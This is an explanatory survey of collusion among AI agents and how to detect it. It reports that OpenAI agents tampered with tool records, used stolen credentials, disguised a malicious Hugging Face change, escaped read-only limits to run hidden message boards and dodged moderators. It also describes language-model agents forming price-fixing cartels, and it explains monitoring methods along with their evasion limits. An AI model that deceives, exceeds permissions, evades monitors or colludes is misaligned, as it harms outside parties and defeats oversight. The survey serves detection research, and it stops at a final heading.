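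OpenAI's report states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR found altered results in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both can be true if the graders and monitors use a different log from the transcripts METR received, or if OpenAI was referring to other attempts, but neither report explains the difference. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

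The agents' written reasoning seems to have been more reliable than their tool records. A search found no evidence that agents planned to manipulate their own reasoning. Much of METR's account depends on the reasoning being reliable, because it was often the only way to tell why an agent had sent or followed a message.

### Analysis by a model that took part

METR had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects there were other errors it didn't catch.

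The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

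METR noticed no deliberate lie, but it is not confident that it would have recognised one. A check by a model from another developer would have been useful, at least on a sample, but METR doesn't report running one. Without AI help, METR could not have covered this much material in six days. It estimates that the analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

### The terms of access

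OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, and nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. The seven agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a broader pattern. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report.

Critics objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow. Some argued that an investigation isn't independent if the company being investigated can edit the result and decide whether the investigators can return. They also pointed out that agents had already been using improvised boards for weeks when the review period began, so the chosen dates left out the origin of the behaviour.

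The investigation at OpenAI fell short of the standard METR itself had described in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, that standard would let outside investigators run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data. The investigators at OpenAI interviewed nine researchers and eventually received a nearly complete set of transcripts for the period, but they could not run the main model or search its training data.

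The investigators answered some of these objections in their report. They accepted no payment, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes it. They add that OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied the data they had found missing. They stand by their main claims, but admit that worry about discouraging other companies from allowing such investigations influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

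The criticism is strongest on the questions that OpenAI excluded. It is weaker on what happened on the board between July 8 and 13, because the sampling test is good evidence that OpenAI did not withhold a large part of the record.

### A second board on a German wiki

Nine days after the two reports, outsiders published evidence of another board. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most of the posts were on a German-language wiki that people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade. The people who found the board, including Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, told Reuters they had been searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent behaviour.

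The agents had to answer series of questions by looking things up online, often with only about a minute for each later question. They should have been able only to read the internet, but they found a way to write to it and used the wiki to exchange answers. Their first posts there, on May 24, were mostly lists of useful links. According to Willison's summary, a moderator noticed the posts on June 2, and agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16.

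Anyone could read this record, and the finders reconstructed many deleted pages from the edit history. But they did not have the agents' reasoning or tool records. On June 20, for example, one agent posted a way around a network restriction, and another wrote 14 minutes later that it had worked. METR could often check an agent's transcript to see whether it had really read and used such advice, but the wiki's finders had only the agent's word. Some agents may also have read pages without posting, so nobody can tell from the posts how many agents benefited from the answers.

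On June 19, a wiki agent noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so it created a backup whose name began with "ZZZ" to make it survive longer. The July agents used "zz" to put messages at the top of a list. Both groups had a practical reason to care about alphabetical order, which is enough to explain the resemblance without assuming that a code passed from one group to the other. The people who found the wiki also think the groups were separate. The two groups had different tasks, and the wiki agents had stopped posting by the time the July board began.

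The visitor records provide indirect evidence of when OpenAI learned of the board. The first visits to the wiki from internet addresses linked to the company were on June 21. Agents abruptly stopped editing the next day, though they returned briefly on July 1 and 2. The finders infer that OpenAI had discovered the board and intervened.

On September 5, Satter reported that OpenAI had acknowledged its agents' use of wiki sites as message boards and called for more transparency about such incidents. OpenAI described the episode as misalignment similar to cases it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry has no standard for reporting them. Fortune (2026) notes that the company did not say what it had known or when. A spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack and so did not belong in a report about it. The wiki may have been unrelated, but the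 report's narrow scope gave METR no mandate to look for other message boards, even though OpenAI researchers had told METR that these models had been improvising them since at least May.

METR says that improvised boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents, and it points to AISI's *Incident Report* on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents in those tests took 19 unapproved actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures can't show how common such boards are, because they count actions against outsiders rather than messages between agents. AISI noticed the problem through unusual data transfers leaving its systems. OpenAI's investigation in July also began with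 a security alert about unusual activity on its network, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

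## Measuring statistical dependence between agents

The agents on OpenAI's message board wrote to each other in English, but agents can also coordinate through timing, word choice or actions alone, which leaves a less readable record. Their behaviour should still be statistically dependent, meaning that knowing what one agent did helps predict what another does. An investigator can measure this dependence without first guessing the agents' code.

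Agents can be statistically dependent without any contact, because copies of one model with the same prompt tend to react to the same events in the same way. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) built an extreme case in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*. They separately trained twelve small neural networks, in three groups of four, each to copy its group's fixed rule. The networks never exchanged anything, but members of a group chose the same action 98.4% of the time when they received the same input, and two standard clustering methods found three perfect "coalitions" in the actions.

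Mutual information between the networks' internal states also showed the three groups when all the networks received the same inputs, but the groups disappeared when each network received its own random inputs. Berg and colleagues conclude that internal states are more reliable than behaviour. However, they clustered the behaviour only under shared inputs, and the change of inputs is enough to explain the difference.

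The behavior of language models in separate games can also be correlated. In their original January 2026 experiments with GPT-4o, Buscemi and colleagues tracked cooperation over ten rounds. Round-by-round cooperation in games without messages had a correlation of 0.435 with that in games with English messages. The correlation with the English games was only slightly higher, at 0.486, for games where agents sent each other decimal numbers. Agents in one game could not influence agents in another, so most of the similarity probably came from the rules they shared.

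### Baselines for chance and shared causes

Investigators therefore have to estimate how much dependence the agents would show without coordinating. They could do this by conditioning on everything that both agents read, but they rarely have a complete list of it, so they usually use shuffled data instead.

With several rollouts of the same task, they can pair agent A's record from one rollout with agent B's from another, hour by hour. These two agents never met, so any dependence between them comes from the model, the prompt and the usual course of the task. Repeating this with many random pairings shows how large the value gets without contact, and gives a p-value:

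$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffled values at least as large as the real one}}{1+\text{number of shuffles}}.$$

With a single rollout, the investigator can instead shift B's record in time relative to A's. Each agent keeps its own pattern, such as alternating between editing and testing, but the two records no longer line up. Each baseline rules out only some innocent explanations.

| Baseline | Explanation it rules out | What can still cause a false alarm |
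|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on shared inputs | The inputs on the investigator's list | Inputs missing from the list |
| Shuffling between rollouts | Habits of the model; the usual course of the task | An event in one rollout, such as a server failure |
| Shifting one record in time | Each agent's own rhythm | Anything that affects both agents at the same moment |
| Swapping agents' identities within a round | Changes that affect the whole group | Honest differences in role |

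The later, four-model experiments by Buscemi and colleagues show why the third column matters. Their shuffling test for listening, applied to repeated games, was significant in 29 of 69 cases when the agents were told to send a message, in 12 of 63 when they were told only to output numbers, and in 3 of 61 when a computer program generated the numbers. The last figure is what chance would produce. The first two may partly reflect each game's history, which both players saw. After a betrayal, for example, one player might write different numbers and the other might stop cooperating, even if neither used the numbers as a signal.

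The January version called these exchanges "covert communication", although the prompt openly told the agents to send each other numbers. The later version calls them "instructed signalling" and doesn't treat them as evidence of spontaneous covert coordination. It also gives an example of a regular exchange that didn't predict an agent's next move. In 18 single-round runs of one game, the cooperative agent sent a row of 4s and the selfish agent answered with a row of 3s. The cooperative agent then cooperated in nine runs and defected in nine.

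### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Coordinating agents often respond to each other after a delay. Time-delayed mutual information, $I(X_t;Y_{t+\ell})$, measures how much agent A's action at time $t$ reveals about agent B's action $\ell$ steps later. B's own action at time $t$, $Y_t$, may also predict its later action, so a careful investigator also conditions on $Y_t$.

Even then, comparing agents two at a time can miss a code completely. For example, if agents A and B each independently include "tidy-up" with probability one half, and agent D skips the tests only when exactly one of them has included it, no pair of agents will show any dependence.

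| A writes "tidy-up" | B writes "tidy-up" | D skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | no |
| no | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes |
| yes | yes | no |

Someone who watches only A learns nothing, because D skips the tests half the time whatever A writes. The same is true of B. But A and B together determine exactly what D does:

$$I(A;D)=0,\qquad I(B;D)=0,\qquad I(A,B;D)=1\text{ bit}.$$

Partial information decomposition separates this case from others. It divides what two sources reveal about a target into redundant information, which either source supplies alone, unique information, which only one of them supplies, and synergistic information, which only the two together supply:

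$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=\text{Red}+\text{Un}_1+\text{Un}_2+\text{Syn}.$$

The information in the example is purely synergistic. If A and B always wrote the same thing and D followed it, the whole bit of information would be redundant. If D followed A and ignored B, it would be unique to A.

Mutual information alone doesn't determine the four parts (two unique, one redundant and one synergistic). Each source's own information is its unique part plus the redundant part, and the two sources' joint information is the sum of all four, which gives three equations for four unknowns. Researchers therefore have to define one part separately, for instance by setting redundancy to the smaller of $I(X_1;Y)$ and $I(X_2;Y)$. Riedl and Rosas (2026) say in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that no definition is best for every purpose and that the results also depend on which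 parts of the system and which target the researcher picks.

Synergy can occur without coordination. In the table, A and B act independently, and the code is in how D reads them. Software that combined two random inputs in the same way would produce just as much synergy. Redundancy is also ambiguous, because identical copies of an agent that react to the same input produce it without any contact.

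### A guessing game without chat

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looked for synergy in groups of agents that could not talk to each other. In the main experiments, ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They didn't see the other guesses or know the size of the group.

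Agents that all reason alike usually fail to make their guesses add up to a target number. If the target is 173 and ten agents all guess 17, the total is 170. If they all then move to 18, it is 180. The group will swing between these totals until its members choose different numbers, for example with seven guessing 17 and three guessing 18.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt added an invented character with a name, a job and a personality. The third prompt kept the persona and told agents to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

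For the analysis, Riedl measured how far each guess lay from an equal share of the target, sorted these deviations into high and low, and applied four tests:

1. *Pair synergy* is the information that two agents' current guesses give about their next guesses only when taken together. Riedl used the median over all pairs.
2. *Whole against parts* compares how well the group's error $V$ predicts its own next value with how well the agents' separate guesses $X_k$ predict it:
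$$S=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_k I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1}).$$
3. *The coalition test* measures how much three agents jointly reveal about the group's next error, and how much of that the best pair among them misses.
4. *Differentiation* is a regression test of whether some agents consistently guess higher than others or adjust at a different speed.

The whole-against-parts test was significant at the 5% level in only about 3.5% of groups, fewer than chance alone should produce. Riedl nevertheless reports a combined p-value below $10^{-16}$, and the typical score exceeded its baseline under all three prompts. Even if that shows a real tendency across hundreds of groups, the test would be of little use for judging a single rollout. Pair synergy was significant in about 32% of groups (37% with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and 18% with the third prompt).

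The choice of baseline matters a great deal. Riedl's appendix describes shuffling the record in two-round blocks for all agents at once, which keeps the agents aligned with one another. A group could beat that baseline simply because its members follow the same feedback. Riedl therefore also subtracted the behaviour of a simulated player that always guesses the midpoint. With guesses sorted into three levels instead of two, the p-values for pair synergy were:

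| Prompt | After removing each agent's trend over time | After subtracting the simulated player |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
| Persona | 0.000003 | 0.896 |
| Persona and "think about others" | 0.991 | 0.025 |

Riedl considers the simulated player the stricter baseline and concludes that only the third prompt produced complementary behaviour beyond simple feedback-following. But a p-value of 0.025 would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for three prompts, and the results reverse completely between two reasonable baselines, which is a reason for caution.

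The coalition test distinguished the prompts more clearly, as three agents' guesses predicted the group's next error with the third prompt ($p=3.5\times10^{-14}$) but not with the others. There, adding a third agent to the best pair did not improve the prediction, so the agents' information mostly overlapped. Riedl thinks they coordinated by responding to the shared feedback instead of to particular partners. Agents also took on more distinct roles with personas, and still more with the third prompt.

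None of this changed the success rate significantly. In a regression, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better ($p=0.014$). Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models and 100 groups per prompt. Each cell lists results for the plain, persona and third prompts, in that order.

| Model | Groups that hit the target | Groups with differentiated agents |
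|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11%, 14%, 5.5% | 86%, 92%, 80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53%, 59%, 61% | 68%, 77%, 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60%, 75%, 71% | 64%, 77%, 86% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51%, 71%, 58% | 89%, 94%, 97% |

All four models passed the combined test for pair synergy, but only Llama 70B and Qwen3 passed the combined whole-against-parts test. The small Llama model's agents differed from one another in most groups and still nearly always failed, which shows that distinct roles don't amount to teamwork. The Qwen3 agents often got stuck reasoning about the others, so Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering. That instruction may have made their guesses more predictable over time.

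### Finding coalitions in internal states

Berg and colleagues' method finds groups of agents from their internal states. Unlike a trained activation probe, it needs no labelled examples of collusion.

1. Record each agent's activations over many samples.
2. Estimate the mutual information $M_{ij}$ between every pair of agents.
3. Treat the agents as a network in which $M_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between $i$ and $j$.
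4. Split the network into groups $A$ and $B$ where the links between them are weakest, by approximately minimising
$$\frac{\text{cut}(A,B)}{\text{vol}(A)}+\frac{\text{cut}(A,B)}{\text{vol}(B)}.$$
5. Repeat the split inside each group if it still looks divided.

Here $\text{cut}(A,B)$ is the total strength of the links between the groups, and $\text{vol}(A)$ is the sum of the link strengths of every agent in $A$. Dividing by volume makes the method less likely to split off a single weakly connected agent. Because the method always returns some split, the investigator also has to compare the average link strength within groups with the average between them, and a ratio near 1 means the split is meaningless.

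The first validation used twelve small networks in three groups of four, each made up of two pairs. The networks earned rewards for choosing the same action as their group. The method separated the groups cleanly in four of five training runs and found all six pairs in every run. When two networks swapped groups halfway through training, their rewards soon recovered, and the method's grouping matched the new groups in all five runs.

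This evidence is weaker than it looks. Each network received only its own identity and two target signals, one shared by its group and one shared by its pair. The networks could not see each other's actions, so during measurement only the shared signals could make their internal states dependent. The method therefore found networks with shared inputs, a confound that the control experiment removed by using independent inputs.

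The second validation used a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, with no interacting agents. The model read sentences about Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave, and the researchers treated its activations at the four names as four agents. When the text described two teams, the split matched them in all five sets of 200 prompts, though the within-to-between ratio was only about 1.09. When the text described a single team, the same split appeared in one of five sets. When team labels contradicted the interactions in the text, the split followed the labels.

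With real agents, the method might therefore recover the team names in the agents' prompts instead of who works with whom. Berg and colleagues recommend using it for screening, followed by closer inspection, and not for detecting collusion or intent.

### Detection from behaviour alone

When the agents belong to different companies, no investigator is likely to have access to all their internal states. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, by Mohamed Chahine Ghanem, proposes a detector for this situation that uses only messages, tool calls and timing. It combines five kinds of evidence:

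- mutual information between agents' outputs and outcomes, such as who wins an auction, across many runs;
- how far the real match between agents and outcomes departs from matches with shuffled identities;
- unusual word frequencies compared with innocent messages in the same context;
- regularities in the timing of messages and actions;
- regularities in the order and content of tool calls.

A classifier turns these into one score. To limit false alarms to a share $\alpha$, the detector also scores runs without collusion and sets the threshold so that only that share exceeds it. These runs must match the ones being tested, because the identity test assumes that honest agents are interchangeable, but in a real auction a supplier with lower costs will win more often even without collusion.

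Nobody knows yet how well the detector works, since the paper's result tables contain placeholder numbers instead of measurements. Its theoretical limit holds regardless. If the records of colluding and innocent agents differ by a relative entropy of $\epsilon$, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, then no detector that sees only those records can exceed

$$\text{recall}\le\alpha+\sqrt{\epsilon/2}.$$

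With $\epsilon=0.005$ for one decision, recall can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most 5 percentage points. Longer records raise this limit because $\epsilon$ adds up over independent decisions. After 100 such decisions, $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and the limit is 50 points. Ghanem warns that colluders can exploit this dependence on record length by spreading a message over several sessions, if the monitor analyses each session separately.

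### How much data the estimates need

Mutual information estimated from a small sample is usually too high, because accidental patterns look like information. If two unrelated variables have $a$ and $b$ possible values, the average estimate from $N$ independent observations is about

$$\frac{(a-1)(b-1)}{2N\ln 2}\text{ bits}.$$

For two independent yes-or-no variables and 20 observations, the estimated mutual information averages only 0.04 bits above the true value of zero. But if an investigator uses three yes-or-no agents to predict a yes-or-no outcome over ten rounds, the agents have eight possible combinations, and the average estimate is about 0.5 bits out of a maximum of 1, even when the true value is zero. Successive rounds of one rollout are rarely independent, which makes this bias worse.

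Berg and colleagues sorted activations into eight levels and used 200 prompts, so even unrelated activations would show about 0.18 bits of mutual information. This bias is similar for every pair, so it shouldn't create false groups, but it pushes the within-to-between ratio toward 1. Buscemi and colleagues left out any test with fewer than 60 message–action pairs. Riedl used a correction that adds half an observation to every possible outcome, but still had limited data because about 23% of the groups hit the target before round ten. Ghanem's calibration needs about 1,000 collusion-free runs to guarantee a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000.

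Estimation quickly gets harder as the number of agents grows. Ten agents with two possible actions each have 1,024 joint states, far more than can occur in a short game. A full decomposition has 4 parts for two sources, 18 for three, 166 for four and 7,579 for five. Riedl and Rosas consider it intractable for six or more sources and suggest analysing small subsets or using summary measures. A search limited to pairs and triples can miss a code that needs four agents, and it can still be very large. The 1,200 agents on OpenAI's board would form 719,400 pairs and about 287 million triples.

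Riedl's whole-against-parts score has another problem in large groups, because it subtracts each agent's information separately and so counts shared information once per agent. If the group's error is recorded only as high or low, its current value can provide at most 1 bit of information about its next value. If ten similar agents each provided 0.15 bits about that next value, the score would subtract 1.5 bits and be negative however well the agents coordinated.

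### Dependence without intent or harm

Even strong evidence that one agent's output changed another's behaviour doesn't show that either meant to coordinate. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared storage space that the prompt presented as each agent's own. Two of the agents held complementary halves of one calculation, and no prompt mentioned other agents.

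In two independently built versions of the experiment, both agents reached the right answer in 49 of 50 runs of one version and 47 of 50 of the other. When the researchers replaced the shared workspace with a private one for each agent, with the same interface, the pair never succeeded. This is much better evidence of dependence than a correlation, because the researchers removed the channel and kept the tasks the same. But the agents may have thought they were reading their own saved work. GPT-6 Astra agents read one another's entries in all 50 runs with an instruction to check the workspace again before submitting, and in 1 of 50 without it.

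Some of those reads did not involve cooperation. In one run, two agents with separate tasks both saved their answers under the name "eighth_term". One of them then read the other's number, decided it was wrong and submitted its own. A monitor that counted such reads would record contact between the agents, although they had only chosen the same obvious name. Abrahamsson and colleagues warn against treating these name collisions as intentional.

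Dependence is just as poor an indicator of harm. Riedl's third prompt produced the strongest dependence by instructing agents to complement one another, which is what the operator wanted. Two reviewers will also agree more often than chance whether they both reject unsafe code or have agreed to approve each other's bad changes.

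## Detecting tacit collusion from prices, bids and outcomes

Firms can keep prices high without talking to each other, so economists have long looked for collusion in prices, bids and profits instead of messages. Many of their tests also work on AI agents that sell, bid or divide up work.

### How high prices survive without an agreement

Suppose two sellers each pay 1 to produce a unit. In the competitive outcome, where each seller sets its most profitable price given the other's, both charge 1.47 and earn 0.22 per period. If both instead charged 1.92, the price a monopolist who owned both firms would set, each would earn 0.34. But if one seller cut its price to 1.66 while the other stayed at 1.92, it would earn about 0.41 for that period. Sellers that meet only once therefore have a strong reason to undercut.

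Sellers that meet repeatedly can punish a price cut. If the rival responds by charging the competitive price from then on, the undercutter gains 0.07 once and loses 0.12 in every later period. Let $\delta$ be the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. The price cut doesn't pay if

$$0.07\le 0.12\,(\delta+\delta^2+\dots)=0.12\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which holds when $\delta$ is above roughly 0.4. Nobody has to propose anything, as long as each seller expects a price cut to start a price war.

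The profit-gain index measures how far sellers have moved from competition toward monopoly:

$$\Delta=\frac{\text{observed profit}-\text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit}-\text{competitive profit}}.$$

If the two sellers earn 0.31 each, the index is $(0.31-0.22)/(0.34-0.22)=0.75$.

In a simulation, researchers can calculate both benchmarks exactly. In a real market they have to estimate costs and demand, and small errors matter. If the true competitive profit were 0.28 instead of 0.22, the same sellers would score only 0.5.

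### Programs that learned to punish

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues introduced this index in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), which studied simple learning programs in the market described above. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the last period's two prices. It kept a table of how much profit it expected in the long run from each price $a$ in each situation $s$. After earning a profit $\pi$ and reaching a new situation $s'$, it updated one entry:

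$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right].$$

In this method, called Q-learning, $\alpha$ sets how quickly new experience replaces old. The programs began by choosing prices at random and experimented less over time.

Across the learning settings the researchers tried, the average profit gain was between 70% and 90%. In their main example it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

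High prices alone don't prove collusion, because programs that learn badly may fail to find a more profitable lower price. In an earlier study, Waltman and Kaymak found that Q-learning programs raised prices even when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits, so they could not have been punishing each other.

Calvano and colleagues forced one pricing program to cut its price for a single period, then let both programs continue as they had learned. The rival cut its price in response, and the two usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54 whatever the size of the forced cut. In over 95% of cases, this punishment made the cut unprofitable. After a small forced cut, both programs went on to charge even less than the forced price, which would be odd if they were only drifting back to their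 old prices.

Two further checks are evidence against poor learning as the explanation. In the main example, the programs' profit was on average only 0.2% below the most they could have earned against the same rival. When the researchers lowered $\delta$ to 0.35, so that future punishment mattered little, the profit gain fell to 16%.

With typical settings, however, the programs needed about 850,000 periods of practice to settle down, which made many economists doubt that such collusion would arise in real markets.

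### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each agent saw its cost, the last 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of the competitor being a computer program. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

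The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. One repeated the instruction not to undermine profitability, and the other included a reminder that charging less than the competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the profitability prompt led to significantly higher prices and to profits close to the monopoly level. With either prompt, GPT-4 answered in all 20 test questions that undercutting sells more, so the difference came from what the prompt emphasised rather than from new information.

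Later runs tested the undercutting prompt with an added instruction to prefer earlier profits. They also tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, with the profitability prompt. The last column shows the profit-gain index, calculated from the averages that Fish and colleagues report, with sales in units of 100.

| Sellers | Average price | Average profit | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.29 | 0 |
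| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 1.69 | 28.62 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt with preference for early profit | 1.69 | 28.25 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2, profitability prompt | 1.79 | 27.19 | 0.43 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 33.75 | 1 |

GPT-5.2 charged more than GPT-4 did with the undercutting prompt but earned less. Two sellers that always charged 1.79 would have a profit gain of about 0.89, so the GPT-5.2 agents' prices must have varied a lot between sellers, periods or runs. An investigator who looked only at average prices would overestimate how well the agents coordinated.

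Prompt wording also affected profits in auctions where two agents valued an item equally and the winner paid its own bid. Competition should push bids up to the item's full value, leaving no profit. Agents averaged a profit of 11.5% of the value when the prompt stressed the advantage of low bids, and 0.6% when it stressed that high bids win.

### What the sellers' written plans reveal

Fish and colleagues split the pricing agents' plans into 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of these 221 came from agents with the profitability prompt.

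To test whether such plans influenced prices, the researchers restored runs to an earlier period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Across 3,024 of these tests, prices rose by an average of 0.039, or about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes each time, but that alone can't explain the opposite effects.

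The evidence that agents punished each other is weaker. In a regression on the recorded prices, a 10-cent price cut by a competitor was associated with an agent cutting its own price in the next period by about 1 cent under the profitability prompt and about 0.2 cents under the undercutting prompt. Even summed over later periods, these responses are too small to make a modest price cut unprofitable in this market. The agents may have expected retaliation that rarely came, or failed to find a more profitable price.

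GPT-4 at least seems competent at pricing. When it was the only seller, it found the monopoly price in all three runs, while none of the other four models did so in any run. This test helps rule out simple incompetence, but competing against another seller is harder. Forcing one agent to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did, would show more directly whether other agents punish the cut.

### Trading agents and divided markets

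In financial markets, high profits can also come from either punishment or a flaw in learning. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated traders that had private information and learned by trial and error. Without communicating, the traders kept their profits above the competitive level. When there was little random trading and many investors ignored information, the traders did this through price-trigger strategies, in which certain price movements set off retaliation. Under other conditions, the cause was over-pruning, a learning bias in which agents rule out strategies too readily.

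Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that collusion means a secret agreement and can't exist without agreement or intent. The objection is partly about terminology, since the economic definition of tacit collusion requires no agreement. It is a stronger objection to calling the learning bias collusion, because agents that have merely ruled out good strategies are not responding to one another's threats. Other traders may suffer in both cases. Retraining the agents separately might fix the bias, but agents that use threats could learn to collude again.

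Agents can also avoid competition by selling different products. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which language-model firms with memory divided markets for several products among themselves without sending each other messages. An investigator who compared rivals' prices for the same product might miss this, because each product may have only one main seller left.

### Price fixing in simulated businesses

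When agents can talk, they sometimes make explicit agreements. The company Andon Labs runs a long test in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each run covers a simulated year and many millions of tokens. In the "Arena" version, several agents compete at one location and can email one another. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes an early case in which Claude agreed with a rival to sell bottled water at three dollars.

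Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less often than its predecessors. The next model, Claude Fable 5, reversed that trend. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs in which Fable 5 was the only model that proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never accepted them. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Chance would produce a difference this large about one time in ten, so the comparison is only suggestive.

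Fable 5's written reasoning made the collusion easy to recognise. In one run it ruled out price fixing as unethical and illegal, then considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to make a deal. But the share of its emails that were about coordination was also more than twice that of Opus 4.8.

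In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, language-model bidders with an optional chat channel negotiated price floors without being prompted to.

Agents don't always keep to such agreements. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that all sellers charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). Vending Times (2026) reports 11 broken agreements by Claude Opus 5 in that test, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. Judging by messages alone would therefore overstate how well the agents cooperated. But Sol's price of $2.14 was still far above cost, so breaking the agreement did not by itself restore competition.

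### Which tests work on stored logs

Investigators can apply some tests to existing records, but others require control over the agents.

| Test | What the investigator needs | Works on stored logs |
|---|---|---|
| Profit-gain index | Profits and good estimates of costs and demand | Yes |
| Forced price cut | A live system or one that can restart from a saved state | No |
| Independence of bids | Bids and cost factors from many auctions | Yes |
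| Price-variance screen | Prices, preferably with costs | Yes |
| Regret audit | Prices, sales and costs, with enough variation in prices | Yes, if the agent tried enough prices |

A forced price cut is the most informative of these tests because it reveals a threat that may never appear in ordinary records. If every seller believes the threat, nobody undercuts, so there is nothing to punish. For language-model agents, the investigator should restore the same state many times, change one price in half the copies and leave the other half unchanged. Without that comparison, random variation could look like punishment.

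### Screening bids and prices

In 2003, Patrick Bajari and Lixin Ye proposed a test for auctions based on the idea that competing bidders should not know one another's private reasons for bidding high or low. The investigator first predicts each bid from public cost factors, such as a construction firm's distance from the site and how busy it is:

$$b_{it}=\beta^\top x_{it}+\varepsilon_{it}.$$

Here $b_{it}$ is firm $i$'s bid in auction $t$, $x_{it}$ lists the cost factors, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the part of the bid they don't explain. Under competition, the unexplained parts of two firms' bids should be unrelated. If they rise and fall together, or one tends to be high when the other is low, the firms may be coordinating. Bajari and Ye also checked whether bidders respond the same way to each rival's costs, since a cartel member may treat fellow members differently from competitors.

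Suppose two agents bid in the same 100 auctions, and the unexplained parts of their bids have a correlation of 0.3. Chance would produce a correlation this strong about two times in a thousand. But if the two are among ten agents and all 45 pairs are tested, the correlation is no longer significant after a Bonferroni correction.

The unexplained parts of two agents' bids can also be correlated because both agents face a cost that wasn't recorded, or because they run on the same language model. Comparing the agents with isolated copies that see the same auctions helps with both problems. The test can also miss collusion. If each agent works out its bid independently and then adds 20%, the unexplained parts remain uncorrelated.

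Variance screens flag prices that are suspiciously stable. They often use the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Weekly prices of 1.80, 1.95, 1.70 and 1.85 have a coefficient of 5.7%, while for prices of 2.15, 2.15, 2.14 and 2.15 it is 0.2%. In 2006, Rosa Abrantes-Metz and colleagues reported that when one bid-rigging conspiracy collapsed, the average price fell by 16% and the standard deviation rose by over 200%.

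Stable prices can also arise without collusion, for example from steady costs or an agent that rarely revises its decisions. And colluding agents don't always keep prices stable. In Calvano and colleagues' main example, about 36% of sessions ended in repeating price cycles, with profit gains still around 80% or more.

If cartels are rare, most markets that a screen flags will not contain a cartel, as with any detector of rare events. Screens are therefore best used to decide where to read messages or force price cuts, which take too many resources to do everywhere.

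### Auditing regret

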